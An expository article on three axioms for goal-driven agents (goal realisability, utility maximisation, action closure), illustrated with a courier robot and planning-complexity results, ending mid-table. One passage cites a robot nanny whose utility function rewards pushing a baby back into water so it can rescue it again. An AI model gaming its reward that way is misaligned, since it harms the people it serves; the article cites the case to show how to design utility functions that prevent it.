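# Goal realisability, utility maximisation and action closure: three axioms for goal-driven agents and when they hold

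## What the three axioms say

A goal-driven agent is a system that chooses its actions to bring about some state of affairs, such as a program that plans truck routes or a robot that carries medicine round a hospital. To prove things about such systems, researchers use formal models that specify the possible states of the world, the available actions, and what the agent believes and wants. Many of these models rest on three assumptions, often unnamed. The first, goal realisability, is that for every goal the agent has, some available course of action achieves it. The second, preference by utility, is that each option has a utility, a number for how good it is, and that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first has higher utility and chooses an option with the highest utility. The third, action closure, is that the agent can carry out every action it may choose, given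 what it believes, and that the action leaves it with beliefs the model also covers.

No publication appears to state the three axioms together under these names. They come from different literatures, though some have been combined before. For example, Rens (2010) wrote a dissertation on agents "both goal and utility driven", with a planner that grew out of a logic of action. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) still lists "Axioms for Goals?" as an open question. The formulas below are therefore a reading of common assumptions, with no single originator. Each formula also contains a word whose meaning varies between models, and the meaning chosen often matters more than the formula.

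### The parts of a model, and a courier robot

Let $S$ be the set of states. Each action $a$ has a precondition $\mathrm{pre}(a)\subseteq S$, and an agent can carry out $a$ only when the state is in that set. The agent usually cannot see the state directly, so it uses its observations to maintain a belief state $b$, which consists of the states it thinks possible, with probabilities where the model has them. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes the standard way to update this belief. The agent first applies its model of the last action's effects to its old belief, then conditions the result on the new observation by Bayes's rule.

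A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action to each sequence of observations, and a plan is a policy written out in steps. A run is one way events can unfold while the agent follows a policy. A goal $G\subseteq S$ is a set of states, any one of which counts as success. Preferences compare options, and a utility function $u$ gives each option a number.

One small example illustrates all of this. A courier robot stands in a hall with a parcel for a ward and 5 units of battery. The short route, through door A, uses 2 units each way. Door A is unlocked with probability 0.8, and the robot does not know whether it is unlocked today. The route through door B is always open but uses 4 units each way. The robot can use 1 unit to find out whether door A is locked. If it tries door A when the door is locked, an alarm goes off and the run ends. The lock does not change during a run, and handing over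 the parcel uses no battery. Delivering the parcel and returning has utility 10, delivering it without returning has 6, and not delivering it has 0.

Three policies matter:

| Policy | Door A unlocked (0.8) | Door A locked (0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Door-A policy: go straight through door A, deliver, come back | delivery and return, 1 unit left: 10 | alarm, no delivery: 0 |
| Door-B policy: go through door B and deliver | delivery only, 1 unit left: 6 | delivery only, 1 unit left: 6 |
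| Check-first policy: check door A, use it if unlocked, otherwise use door B | delivery and return, 0 units left: 10 | delivery only, 0 units left: 6 |

A round trip through door B would use 8 units of battery, more than the robot has, so a robot that goes that way stays in the ward. It has only one unit left, which is not enough to return through door A even on a day when that door is unlocked.

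### Goal realisability

The practice of treating a goal as a set of target states comes from AI planning. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, describe the planners of their time as programs that construct plans to produce states with certain properties, so that each goal splits the possible states into those that satisfy it and those that do not. A section of a standard textbook, Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents' *Agent Design Space*, has the same idea in the language of propositions: an achievement goal is a proposition that the agent wants to be true in a final state. (The textbook also has maintenance goals, which must stay true in every state the agent visits. A modeller can turn one into a set of target states by recording in the state whether anything has gone wrong so far.)

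A planner of this kind is useful only when some plan works. Wellman and Doyle complain that goals offer "no guidance whatever when no such plans can be found". Goal realisability assumes the difficulty away. Let $\Gamma$ be the agent's goals, $\Pi$ the policies available to it and $b_0$ the belief state it starts from:

$$\forall G\in\Gamma\;\;\exists\,\pi\in\Pi:\quad \pi \text{ achieves } G \text{ from } b_0.$$

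The word "achieves" is ambiguous. The goal is weakly realisable if at least one possible run of $\pi$ reaches $G$, and strongly realisable if every possible run does. *Towards Abstraction in ASP with an Application on Reasoning about Agent Policies* (2018) uses the strong condition, under which a policy works only if it reaches the goal from all possible initial states and along all the trajectories it allows. A probabilistic reading falls between the two and requires the policy to reach $G$ with probability at least $p$, a threshold the modeller picks. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) supplies the probability needed for this reading, that of a given policy achieving a given goal from a given starting state.

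The courier example shows how the readings differ. The goal that the parcel is in the ward is strongly realisable, because the door-B and check-first policies achieve it whatever the state of the lock. The more demanding goal that the parcel is in the ward and the robot is back in the hall is only weakly realisable, because no policy achieves it on 5 units if door A is locked. The highest probability of success for this second goal is 0.8, which both the door-A and check-first policies reach. The same robot therefore satisfies the axiom if the modeller sets $p=0.8$ but not if the modeller sets $p=0.9$.

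That 0.8 also comes entirely from ignorance, since the door is locked or unlocked before the robot moves. A porter who had just tried the handle would know whether the round trip is possible today. So realisability can be defined relative to the facts or to the agent's beliefs. A weaker version of the axiom, familiar from work on intention, requires only that the agent believe its goals are achievable. The formula above starts from $b_0$ because the agent has to choose using those beliefs.

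Success can depend on belief in the same way. *A Computationally Grounded Model for Goal Processing in BDI Agents* counts a goal as achieved when it follows from what the agent believes (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, a common architecture for software agents). Levine illustrates the risk with a pizza drone whose map mislabels a highway as the delivery address, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. The drone has achieved its goal according to its own beliefs, but not under the definition used here, in which goals are sets of states of the world.

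Some models drop the threshold. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines an intention as a set of states that the agent has committed to reaching, and requires the agent's policy to maximise the probability of reaching it, even if that maximum is tiny. *General agents contain world models* (2025) similarly uses a failure rate $\delta$ to bound how far the agent's chance of success may fall short of an optimal agent's. A courier with $\delta=0$ would still fail to complete the round trip one day in five. These conditions concern the agent's competence, but even a perfectly competent agent can violate goal realisability, which depends on the match between its goals and its world.

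The axiom also depends on what the two sets, $\Gamma$ and $\Pi$, contain. The BDI model just mentioned admits as possible goals only states of affairs that the agent "has the means to achieve", so the axiom holds there by definition, and the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a goal. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) relaxes the "for every goal" requirement. Under its autonomy axiom, goals are drawn at random from a distribution and the agent must perform well enough on at least a share $1-\delta$ of them, so there may be some goals it can never achieve. The choice of $\Pi$ matters too, because a courier whose only available policy was the door-A policy could no longer be sure of delivering the parcel.

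The order of the quantifiers also matters, because the axiom guarantees a policy for each goal separately, but not a single policy for several goals at once. The courier can deliver the parcel, and it can finish the day with at least 4 units of battery by staying where it is. It cannot do both, because even the delivery that uses the least battery leaves it with 3 units.

### Preference by utility

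Goals sort states into only two classes, which is often too coarse. If the courier's only goal is to get the parcel to the ward, the door-B and check-first policies are equally good, although one of them brings the robot home four days out of five. Wellman and Doyle give the example of a hungry monkey, which may well prefer many outcomes without bananas to those in which it gets bananas but takes a very long time or slips on a peel. They therefore define goals in terms of preferences. A proposition is a goal when, all else being equal, the agent likes outcomes in which the proposition is true at least as much as outcomes in which it is false.

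Preferences of this sort belong to decision theory, and so does the habit of measuring them with numbers. Let $X$ be the set of options and $Y\subseteq X$ the options open to the agent at the moment. In one line, the axiom is

$$x\succ y \iff u(x)>u(y)\ \text{ for all } x,y\in X,\qquad\text{and the agent's choice from } Y \text{ lies in } \arg\max_{x\in Y}u(x).$$

The first half of the axiom implies that the agent has a weak order, meaning a preference relation that is complete (it can compare any two options) and transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C). This follows because real numbers are ordered in the same way. The agent can be indifferent between an apple and a banana, since both can have the same number, but it can't lack a view about how they compare. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) distinguishes these two conditions. The second half is about behaviour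 and does not follow from the first, because an agent could rank its options perfectly and then choose badly. Some accounts consider only behaviour. In the classical account that *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) summarises, an agent is rational if it acts *as though* it had beliefs and preferences and maximised expected utility, whatever is going on inside it.

What are the options, though? The formula has only an $X$, and at least three kinds of thing turn up in its place.

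Most often $X$ contains outcomes. A modeller still has to decide how much an outcome includes, and Wellman and Doyle allow it to be either the state in which a plan ends or the whole history of states. Yun, Oren and Croitoru (2022), in *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction*, show how much this choice can matter. Their example is a robot nanny with utility 0.5 for a state in which it has rescued a baby from the water and −0.2 for a state in which the baby is in the water. If the robot can collect the 0.5 again with a second rescue, it has an incentive to push the baby back in. They therefore score sequences of states, but a plain average doesn't penalise the push, since it gives 0.15 both to a single rescue and to a rescue followed by a push and a second rescue. One of their alternatives, which takes blame into account, gives 0 to the first sequence and −0.1 to the second. The courier's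 utilities depend only on how the run ends, which is harmless here because nothing it does along the way matters to anyone.

A modeller can also assign utility to goals. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) defines a goal as a set of requirements paired with a positive whole number for the gain from meeting them. In its example, running a hospital in a disaster area is worth 25 and organising a camp for survivors is worth 18. These numbers only rank complete outcomes once the modeller adds a rule for combining them.

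If $X$ contains actions, the numbers need an interpretation, because an action is rarely good in itself. Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, assigns utility to states and compares two actions by what each is likely to lead to, weighting the states after success and failure by their probabilities. Applied one step at a time, this method doesn't help the courier choose, because no single action delivers the parcel and so every first action scores 0. Checking door A looks especially pointless, since it uses battery and moves nothing. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) avoids this problem by using the agent's beliefs to extend a utility over outcomes to actions, then counting the value of the information an action brings as well as its immediate utility. For the courier, all of the check's value comes from that information.

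The remaining candidates are policies, and they fit the courier best. When the agent knows what each plan will lead to, one plan is better than another exactly when its outcome is better. Under uncertainty, a policy leads only to a probability distribution over outcomes, and a ranking of the outcomes may not be enough to rank the distributions. It is enough for the check-first policy, which the table shows does at least as well as either of the others whether or not door A is locked. This holds for any utility function that puts delivery and return above delivery only, and delivery only above no delivery. But the ranking can't determine which of the door-A and door-B policies is better. The door-A policy offers a good chance of 10 with a risk of 0, while the door-B policy offers a certain 6, so to compare them the agent needs to know how much better 10 is than 6.

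Ordinal utilities only rank outcomes, whereas the differences between cardinal utilities also matter. Expected utility needs the cardinal kind. Levine states von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that cardinal utilities exist for any agent whose preferences between lotteries over outcomes meet four conditions. These utilities are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit. Going from outcomes to policies can still require another assumption. In the work on rewards that Abel and Ho review, preferring one policy to another means preferring its outcomes from some point in time onwards, regardless of how they compare before then. They call this "one natural view", which seems about right, but it is a convention, and anyone who relies on it in a model should say so.

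### Action closure

Preconditions come from logics of action, and in particular from the situation calculus, a logical language for describing how actions change the world. *Reasoning about Probabilities in Dynamic Systems using Goal Regression* (2013), which follows the logician Raymond Reiter, has an axiom of the form $Poss(A(\vec x),s)\equiv\Pi_A(\vec x,s)$ for each kind of action. In words, it is possible to do $A$ in situation $s$ exactly when the condition $\Pi_A$ holds there. Action closure uses this idea to tie together what an agent chooses and what it can do. Let $\mathcal B$ be the belief states of the model, $C(b)$ the actions the agent may choose in $b$, and $b^{a,o}$ the belief state that results from doing $a$ and then observing $o$:

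$$\forall b\in\mathcal B\;\;\forall a\in C(b):\quad a \text{ is executable in } b,\ \text{ and } b^{a,o}\in\mathcal B \text{ for every observation } o \text{ that can follow.}$$

"Executable" can be read in two ways. Reiter's axiom refers to the actual situation, so on that reading an action is executable when its precondition is true. The courier can go through door A if it is unlocked. An agent that does not know the facts cannot apply this test, so the second reading uses the agent's beliefs. An action is strictly executable in $b$ when its precondition holds in every state the agent thinks possible, or $b\subseteq\mathrm{pre}(a)$ if we treat $b$ as a set. The precondition for going through door A includes the door being unlocked. At the start the courier thinks the door might be locked, so the action is not strictly executable, even on a day when it would have succeeded. It becomes strictly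 executable after the courier checks the door and finds it unlocked.

The two tests can also give different results in the other direction. Suppose the courier kept yesterday's note that door A was unlocked and treated it as certain. Going through the door would then be strictly executable according to the courier's beliefs, but on some days the alarm would still go off. Strict executability protects an agent from uncertainty it recognises, but not from false beliefs.

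*Towards Abstraction in ASP with an Application on Reasoning about Agent Policies* uses a weaker reading, in which a sequence of actions is executable if at least one chain of states exists along which each action leads to the next state. The courier's dash through door A counts as executable because such a chain exists when the door is unlocked. The paper is nevertheless strict about whether a policy *works*. *Metatheory of actions* discusses a similarly optimistic default, the common hypothesis that an action is executable in a context unless one can prove that it is not. It objects that this is "not always intuitive", for instance when one wants to be sure that all possible executions lead to the goal.

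The facts that determine whether an action is possible in the model are only the conditions the modeller has written down. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) notes that under a precondition axiom no further condition, such as a broken motor, can make the action impossible. The model may therefore imply that a courier with a broken motor can move, although a real one could not.

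A modeller can also remove the problem by redescribing the action. In Garcia's model an action is a function from states to states with no precondition, and failure is an outcome with its own probability. To treat the courier's door that way, one could replace "go through door A" with "try door A", drop the lock from the precondition, and list the alarm among the possible effects. Action closure would then hold for this choice, provided $\mathcal B$ had a belief state for the aftermath of the alarm. But the alarm would go off just as often as before, so the lock stays in the precondition here. A utility function can rank the door-A policy, but action closure, read strictly, does not allow the robot to choose it.

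The second half of the formula requires that the agent always land in a belief state the model contains. A check leaves the courier in one of two belief states, unlocked with 4 units left or locked with 4 units left, and $\mathcal B$ must contain both. The agent may still run out of actions, in which case the axiom holds trivially. This happens when the courier has gone through door B after a check and handed over the parcel, because its battery is then empty and $C(b)$ contains nothing.

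"Closure" also has an older meaning in this area that is easy to confuse with action closure. Yun and colleagues define the closure of a set of worlds as the smallest set that contains them and every world reachable from them by applying actions repeatedly. In their nanny example, the closure of the single world in which the baby is safe is all four worlds of the model. The situation calculus similarly defines its situations as the smallest set that contains the initial one and is closed under doing actions. A closure in this sense exists for any starting point and any list of actions, because one builds it by adding whatever is missing, whereas action closure is a claim about an agent's choices and beliefs that can be false.

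The courier example shows how much the two differ. Suppose we collect every state the robot can reach from the hall by actions whose preconditions are true, starting once with door A unlocked and once with it locked. The alarm is not among these states, because going through door A is not an applicable action when the door is locked. A designer who computed only the reachable states would therefore find nothing wrong. But the robot cannot tell whether the door is locked, so it could still choose door A and set off the alarm one day in five.

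## Deciding whether a goal can be achieved

Collecting the states an agent can reach is enough to test goal realisability in classical planning, the simplest kind of model, where the agent knows which state it starts in and each action has exactly one result. It is not enough to test action closure, as the courier's alarm shows. *Re-examining the Planning Basis of Goal-driven Autonomy Problems* (Cardona-Rivera, Gardone and colleagues) lists eight assumptions that define classical planning, including that the number of states is finite, that only the agent's actions change anything, and that the agent has complete knowledge of the current state. Dropping these assumptions makes goal realisability harder to check, and for one natural version of the question, no program can give the right answer in every case.

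### Known states and predictable actions

Write $s_0$ for the initial state and $\mathrm{result}(s,a)$ for the state that action $a$ produces in $s$. This program decides whether some plan reaches the goal $G$:

```
reached  := {s0}
frontier := {s0}
while frontier is not empty:
    if frontier contains a state in G:
        return "achievable"
    new := all states result(s, a) with s in frontier and s in pre(a),
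           leaving out those already in reached
    reached  := reached together with new
    frontier := new
return "not achievable"
```

The program always stops, because there are finitely many states and none enters the frontier twice. It also reaches a goal state whenever a plan exists. The states along a plan that reaches $G$ start at $s_0$, and each later state is one applicable action away from the one before, so the program adds them all unless it finds a goal state sooner. If it also records which action first led to each state, it can trace a plan back from the goal state, and that plan has as few steps as possible.

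For the courier, a state consists of the robot's location, its battery, whether it has delivered the parcel, and the state of the lock, which never changes. The table shows what the program adds in each round when the robot knows the state of the lock. It leaves out checking the door, which would be pointless here. The program continues after it finds a goal state so that the table shows the whole set.

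| Round | Door A unlocked | Door A locked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | hall, 5 units, carrying | hall, 5 units, carrying |
| 1 | ward, 3, carrying; ward, 1, carrying | ward, 1, carrying |
| 2 | hall, 1, carrying; ward, 3, delivered; ward, 1, delivered | ward, 1, delivered |
| 3 | hall, 1, delivered | nothing new |
| 4 | nothing new | |

The robot can deliver the parcel on both kinds of day. It can deliver and return only when door A is unlocked, because a round trip that goes through door B even once takes at least 6 units.

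In Cardona-Rivera and colleagues' model, an action whose precondition fails leaves the state unchanged. This makes no difference to the program above, since an action that changes nothing adds no new state. It would matter later, for a robot that doesn't know whether the door is locked, because trying a locked door would do nothing instead of setting off the alarm.

### When there are too many states to list

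The program visits each state once and tries each action there, so its running time is roughly the number of states times the number of actions. This is fast when the states are listed explicitly, but modellers rarely list them. They describe a state by conditions that are true or false, and $n$ conditions give $2^n$ states. A hospital with 30 doors, each locked or unlocked, has more than a billion states, even without counting the robot's possible positions.

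In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete when the input is a compact description of this sort. STRIPS was an early planner whose notation gives each action a list of preconditions and a list of conditions that it makes true or false. A problem is in PSPACE if a program can solve it with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class. Bylander makes the usual assumption, unproven when he wrote, that no program can solve them all in polynomial time.

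Although the shortest plan may have exponentially many steps and would not fit in so little memory, the program can manage because it never writes the plan down. To find out whether some plan leads from $s$ to $t$ in at most $N$ steps, it tries every state $m$ as a midpoint and runs itself on the two halves, from $s$ to $m$ and from $m$ to $t$, allowing half as many steps for each. With 30 conditions, about 30 halvings bring every leg down to a single step, so the program never stores more than a few dozen states at once. This takes longer because the program works out the same legs repeatedly.

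The problem stays PSPACE-complete even if each action has at most two preconditions, neither of them negative, and at most two effects. It gets easier if actions only make conditions true. No plan then needs more steps than there are conditions, and the problem is NP-complete, which means that a program can check a proposed plan quickly even though finding one may take very long. The courier problem doesn't meet this restriction, because going through a door makes "the robot is in the hall" false. If actions have no preconditions at all, a program can decide the question in polynomial time, so much of the difficulty comes from preconditions. The case of one precondition and one effect per action is still open. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) note in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* that it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, but nobody knows whether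 it is harder.

A limited battery doesn't change the problem's complexity class. Helmert and Röger (2025), in *Planning and Optimization*, state the PSPACE result both for deciding whether a plan exists and for deciding whether one exists within a given total cost. A cleverer planner doesn't change the class either, because Bylander's results hold for any method of solving the problem. He points out that intelligent creatures have no time for intractable computations, and adds: "Presumably, robots don't have the time to perform intractable computations either." These results describe the worst case, however, so a heuristic planner could still handle nearly every delivery a hospital requests. Bylander deliberately sets heuristic methods aside.

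### Actions with several possible outcomes

When an action can have more than one result, the set of reachable states shows which goals an agent might achieve, but not which ones it can guarantee. In an example from Yun and colleagues, John does his homework and then gets either a good grade or a bad one. Their closure, which is the set the program above would collect, contains the world with the good grade, even though John can't make sure he reaches it.

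Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003) distinguish three kinds of solution in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*. A policy $\pi$ is a weak solution if it reaches $G$ on some run and a strong solution if it reaches $G$ on every run, matching weak and strong realisability. It is a strong cyclic solution if, from every state a run can reach, continuing to follow $\pi$ can still lead to $G$.

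Strong cyclic solutions are for tasks that an agent can only accomplish by trying repeatedly. Nebel and Mattmüller (2014), in *AI Planning*, give the examples of hitting a coconut to break it, where a failed attempt changes nothing, and building a house of cards, where a failed attempt takes the builder further from the goal. Neither task has a strong solution, because no number of attempts guarantees success. Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, gives the example of throwing a die until it lands on six. The chance of not having thrown a six is still about 2.6% after 20 throws, but it approaches zero as the throws continue, so the probability of eventually throwing a six is 1.

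This depends on an assumption about chance called fairness. Roughly, if the agent keeps taking the same action in the same state, every outcome the model allows must eventually occur. *Qualitative Numeric Planning* (2019) describes strong solutions as winning strategies against an adversary and strong cyclic solutions as winning strategies against nature. An adversary could make the coconut survive every blow. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (2019) gives a similar example, in which a robot repeatedly tries to remove a block from a table, and names a precise condition, state strong fairness, under which such retrying must succeed.

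Suppose the robot hands over its parcel through a hatch that jams half the time, independently on each attempt. Handing over uses no battery, so the robot can keep trying, and delivery through door B is strong cyclic but no longer strong. If each attempt used 1 unit, the robot would arrive with enough battery for only one attempt, and delivery by that route would be only weakly realisable. To keep retrying, an agent must be able to return to its earlier state, which it can't do if every action uses up some resource.

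The lock on door A does not change between attempts, so fairness gives no reason to expect a retry to succeed after a failure. Suppose a modeller treated the lock as chance too, with "try door A" succeeding or failing at random, and failure left the robot in the hall with the same battery. A program looking for strong cyclic solutions would then conclude that the robot eventually gets through, but on one day in five it would stay in the hall for ever.

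Some models contain both kinds of uncertainty. *Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT* (2018) lets the modeller tag each action as fair or unfair. In its example, an agent moves up and down one side of a grid but doesn't control how many cells it moves. Its goal is to cross to the opposite cell when an opponent isn't there. Strong planning is the special case in which every action is unfair, and strong cyclic planning is the case in which every action is fair.

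To check for a strong solution, a program usually works backwards from the goal. Define

$$\mathrm{SPre}(X)=\{\,s : \text{some action applicable in } s \text{ has all its possible results in } X\,\}.$$

The strong preimage of $X$, written $\mathrm{SPre}(X)$, is the set of worlds in which some available action has all its possible results in $X$. The program starts with $X=G$, adds $\mathrm{SPre}(X)$ to $X$, and repeats until nothing changes. A strong solution exists exactly when the final $X$ contains $s_0$. In the homework example, if the goal is a good grade, the world in which John still has the work to do is never added, because one of the possible results lies outside $X$.

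*OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains* (2011) describes how to extend this to strong cyclic solutions. When the program finds no further strong preimage, it adds a weak preimage, which consists of states where some action has *at least one* result in $X$. It then removes any part of the addition from which an action could lead outside the states collected so far. If nothing is left, it adds more weak preimages. In the coconut case, the state with the whole coconut is added at this stage because hitting the coconut either breaks it or leads back to the same state. Traverso (1999), in *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited*, reports a proof that an algorithm for this problem returns a strong cyclic plan whenever one exists and otherwise stops and reports failure.

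### Hidden facts

All of these programs assume that the agent can see what state it is in, which the courier robot can't. Running the program once for each state the robot might be in is enough to decide weak realisability, which requires only that success be possible from one of those states. This method fails for strong realisability, because the agent may need a different plan in each state without being able to tell which one to use.

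For example, suppose the courier has to finish with the parcel in the ward and at least 1 unit of battery left, and also has to be back in the hall if door A is unlocked. If door A is unlocked, a round trip through it achieves this goal. If it is locked, a one-way trip through door B does. So there is a successful plan for each state of the lock, but no policy succeeds in both, because the robot would have to check the door to know which plan to follow, and checking uses up the unit of battery it has to keep.

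A policy can prescribe different actions in two states only if some observation distinguishes them, so the search has to run over belief states. Rintanen points out that one can treat a partially observable problem as a fully observable problem whose states are the belief states. The agent doesn't control what it will observe, so the possible observations after an action are like the possible outcomes of a nondeterministic action. The backward search for strong and strong cyclic solutions then works as before, but over the much larger set of belief states.

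With probabilities, the program can compute how likely the agent is to succeed. Let $b(G)$ be the probability that belief state $b$ gives to the goal, and let $V(b)$ be the highest probability of success from $b$. For an agent whose runs must end after some fixed number of actions,

$$V(b)=\max\Big\{\,b(G),\ \max_{a}\sum_{o}P(o\mid b,a)\,V\big(b^{a,o}\big)\Big\}.$$

The first term is the value of stopping now, and the second is the value of the best next action, averaged over what the agent may observe. A goal is realisable at threshold $p$ when $V(b_0)\ge p$. It is weakly realisable when $V(b_0)>0$ and, if runs have bounded length, strongly realisable when $V(b_0)=1$. Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld (1994), in *An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning*, built a planner around a test of this kind, which looks for a plan whose probability of success passes a threshold instead of requiring one that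 provably achieves the goal.

Here is the calculation for the courier at the start, with the lock unknown. Setting off the alarm ends the run, so it contributes 0.

| First action | Parcel in the ward | Parcel in the ward and robot back in the hall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go through door A | $0.8\cdot1+0.2\cdot0=0.8$ | $0.8\cdot1+0.2\cdot0=0.8$ |
| Go through door B | 1 | 0 |
| Check door A | $0.8\cdot1+0.2\cdot1=1$ | $0.8\cdot1+0.2\cdot0=0.8$ |

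The highest value in each column is $V(b_0)$. It is 1 for delivery and 0.8 for delivery with return, which agrees with the earlier finding that the first goal is strongly realisable and the second weakly realisable. The check-first policy reaches 0.8 without trying a locked door, so the answer doesn't depend on whether a modeller counts such an attempt as an action the robot can carry out.

### What uncertainty adds to the cost

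Ten conditions give 1,024 states. A belief state without probabilities is a set of states, and there are $2^{1024}$ sets of those, a number with 309 digits. Rintanen brings together what this growth does to the difficulty of deciding whether a plan exists. His table, for problems with several possible initial states, is:

| What the agent can observe | Each action has one result | Actions may have several results |
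| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | PSPACE | EXP |
| Nothing | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| Some things | EXPSPACE | 2-EXP |

EXP contains the problems solvable in time exponential in the size of the description. EXPSPACE contains those solvable with exponential memory, and 2-EXP contains those solvable in doubly exponential time, as in $2^{2^n}$. Each problem in the table is among the hardest in its class. Rintanen proved the results in the bottom row and credits the EXP result to Littman. For every entry in the table, a plan succeeds only if it reaches the goal with probability 1. For nondeterministic actions, allowing loops in the plan does not change the classes. The courier belongs in the bottom left cell because its actions have predictable results once the state of the lock is fixed.

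Rintanen's proof for the case without observations shows why planning is so much harder when the agent doesn't know the initial state. He takes a computation that uses an exponentially long memory tape and encodes it as a planning problem whose description is far too short to mention every cell. The problem tracks only one cell, and the agent doesn't know which. Each action in the plan is correct only if the current cell contains a particular symbol. If it contains a different one, the action's precondition fails for some initial state, namely one in which the current cell is the tracked cell. A plan that works from every initial state must therefore match the contents of the entire tape.

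These problems are all decidable, though deciding them may be slow, because a finite set of states has finitely many subsets. This argument doesn't extend to probabilistic beliefs, because there are infinitely many probability distributions over the same states. Suppose the courier's check were right only nine times in ten, with independent errors, and used no battery. After one report of "unlocked", the robot would believe the door unlocked with probability 36/37, and after two, 324/325. Each further report of "unlocked" would give it a new belief, with a probability closer to 1 but never equal to it.

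Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, proved that the threshold question is undecidable when there is no limit on the length of a run. No program can correctly answer, for every such planning problem and threshold, whether some plan's probability of success exceeds the threshold. Their proof adapts an older result about probabilistic finite automata, simple machines that read a string of symbols and change state at random after each one. It is also undecidable whether some string makes such a machine finish in an accepting state with more than a given probability. If the symbols are actions and the accepting states are the goal, a string is a plan for an agent that observes nothing. Planning for agents that may observe some things includes this case, so it is no easier.

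If some plan's probability of success is above the threshold, a program can find one by going through all finite plans in order of length and computing each one's probability of success. If no such plan exists, the program runs for ever. It can never rule out that a longer plan would succeed because, as Rintanen notes, there is in general no way to derive a maximum length from the threshold. He adds that the same holds for every fixed threshold strictly between 0 and 1. It doesn't hold at 1, where the exact probabilities stop mattering and sets of states are enough. Madani and colleagues also extended their result to approximate versions of the problem, so accepting an approximate answer doesn't help in general.

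The axiom "every goal is realisable with probability at least 0.9" can therefore be true of a model even though no general method would establish it. To make the axiom checkable, a modeller can limit the length of runs, let the agent see the state, or require probability 1. The courier's battery already limits each run to at most six actions, because every action except handing over the parcel uses at least 1 unit.

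### Several goals at once

Goal realisability gives each goal its own policy. To find out whether an agent can achieve goals $G_1,\dots,G_k$ together, one runs the same check on their intersection $G_1\cap\dots\cap G_k$, the set of states in which all of them are true. Checking the goals one by one is not enough, as the courier's conflict between delivering the parcel and keeping 4 units of battery shows. Checking them in pairs isn't enough either. Suppose the robot knows that door A is unlocked, and consider three goals: the parcel is in the ward, the robot is in the hall, and the battery has at least 3 units. In the seven states of the earlier table, every pair is achievable:

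- The robot can deliver and be in the hall, with 1 unit left.
- It can deliver and have 3 units left, if it stays in the ward.
- It can be in the hall with 5 units, if it never sets out.

None of the seven states satisfies all three goals. With $k$ goals there are $2^k$ combinations, so a modeller who wants to know exactly which are compatible may have to check many of them.

The intersection requires the goals to be true at the same moment. If "at least 4 units" only had to be true at some time during the run, it would not conflict with any other goal, since the robot starts with 5. To test goals that may be true at different times, a modeller can record in the state which ones the agent has already achieved.

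Having more goals usually doesn't put the problem of deciding whether a plan exists in a harder complexity class. One can replace many goals with one by adding a final action that has all the goals as preconditions and makes a single new condition true. Bylander found an exception when each action has at most one precondition. The problem can then be solved in polynomial time if the number of goals has a fixed limit, but it is PSPACE-complete without that limit. The final action isn't allowed in this case because it would need several preconditions.

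Thresholds need extra care, because even a single policy that achieves each of two goals with high probability may not often achieve both together. If it achieves one with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$, the probability of achieving both could be as low as $p+q-1$, or 0 if that is negative. For example, if each goal has probability 0.8, the probability of achieving both could be as low as 0.6. The check-first policy is an extreme case because it ends in the hall with probability 0.8, in the ward with probability 0.2, and never in both.

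A modeller can also set a separate threshold for each goal and look for one policy that meets them all. If the courier must deliver with certainty and return with probability at least 0.8, only the check-first policy qualifies among the three. If the courier must also be certain to have 1 unit left at the end, none of the three qualifies.

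## Goals that cannot be achieved, and what agents do with them

Goal realisability sometimes fails in practice, and software engineers have worked out a full list of the ways it can. Letier and van Lamsweerde's *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration* (2002) is a paper in requirements engineering, the field concerned with deciding what a planned system must do and which part of it is responsible for what. Their agents include programs, sensors, machines and people. They want designers to assign a goal to an agent only if the agent can realise it, so they need a definition of "realise".

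### Why an agent cannot realise a goal

Letier and van Lamsweerde describe an agent by the variables it monitors and the variables it controls. Its behaviour is a transition system, which lists the values the agent may give its controlled variables next, given everything it has monitored and controlled so far. This is like a policy, except that it can leave the agent some choice. A goal in their framework is a set of histories, or whole sequences of states, and not just a set of states. Let $\mathrm{RUN}(ag)$ be the histories that a transition system for agent $ag$ can produce, and $\mathrm{HIST}(G)$ the histories that goal $G$ allows. Then

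$$G \text{ is realisable by } ag \iff \mathrm{RUN}(ag)=\mathrm{HIST}(G)\ \text{ for some transition system of } ag.$$

Strong realisability would only need $\mathrm{RUN}(ag)\subseteq\mathrm{HIST}(G)$, so that every run is a success. Requiring $\mathrm{RUN}(ag)=\mathrm{HIST}(G)$ adds that the agent must be able to achieve the goal without restricting itself more than the goal requires. Suppose a controller in a mine must switch on a pump whenever the water is high, but cannot sense the water level. It could leave the switch on permanently and never violate the goal. This counts as a success under goal realisability, but not for Letier and van Lamsweerde, because the goal doesn't require the pump to run when the water is low.

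They prove that a goal is unrealisable in their sense exactly when at least one of five conditions holds. The examples in this table are theirs, except the last, which comes from the courier example.

| Cause | Example | Possible repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The goal depends on something the agent cannot observe | An autopilot must enable reverse thrust when the plane is moving on the runway, but cannot detect that it is | Add a sensor that detects the wheels turning |
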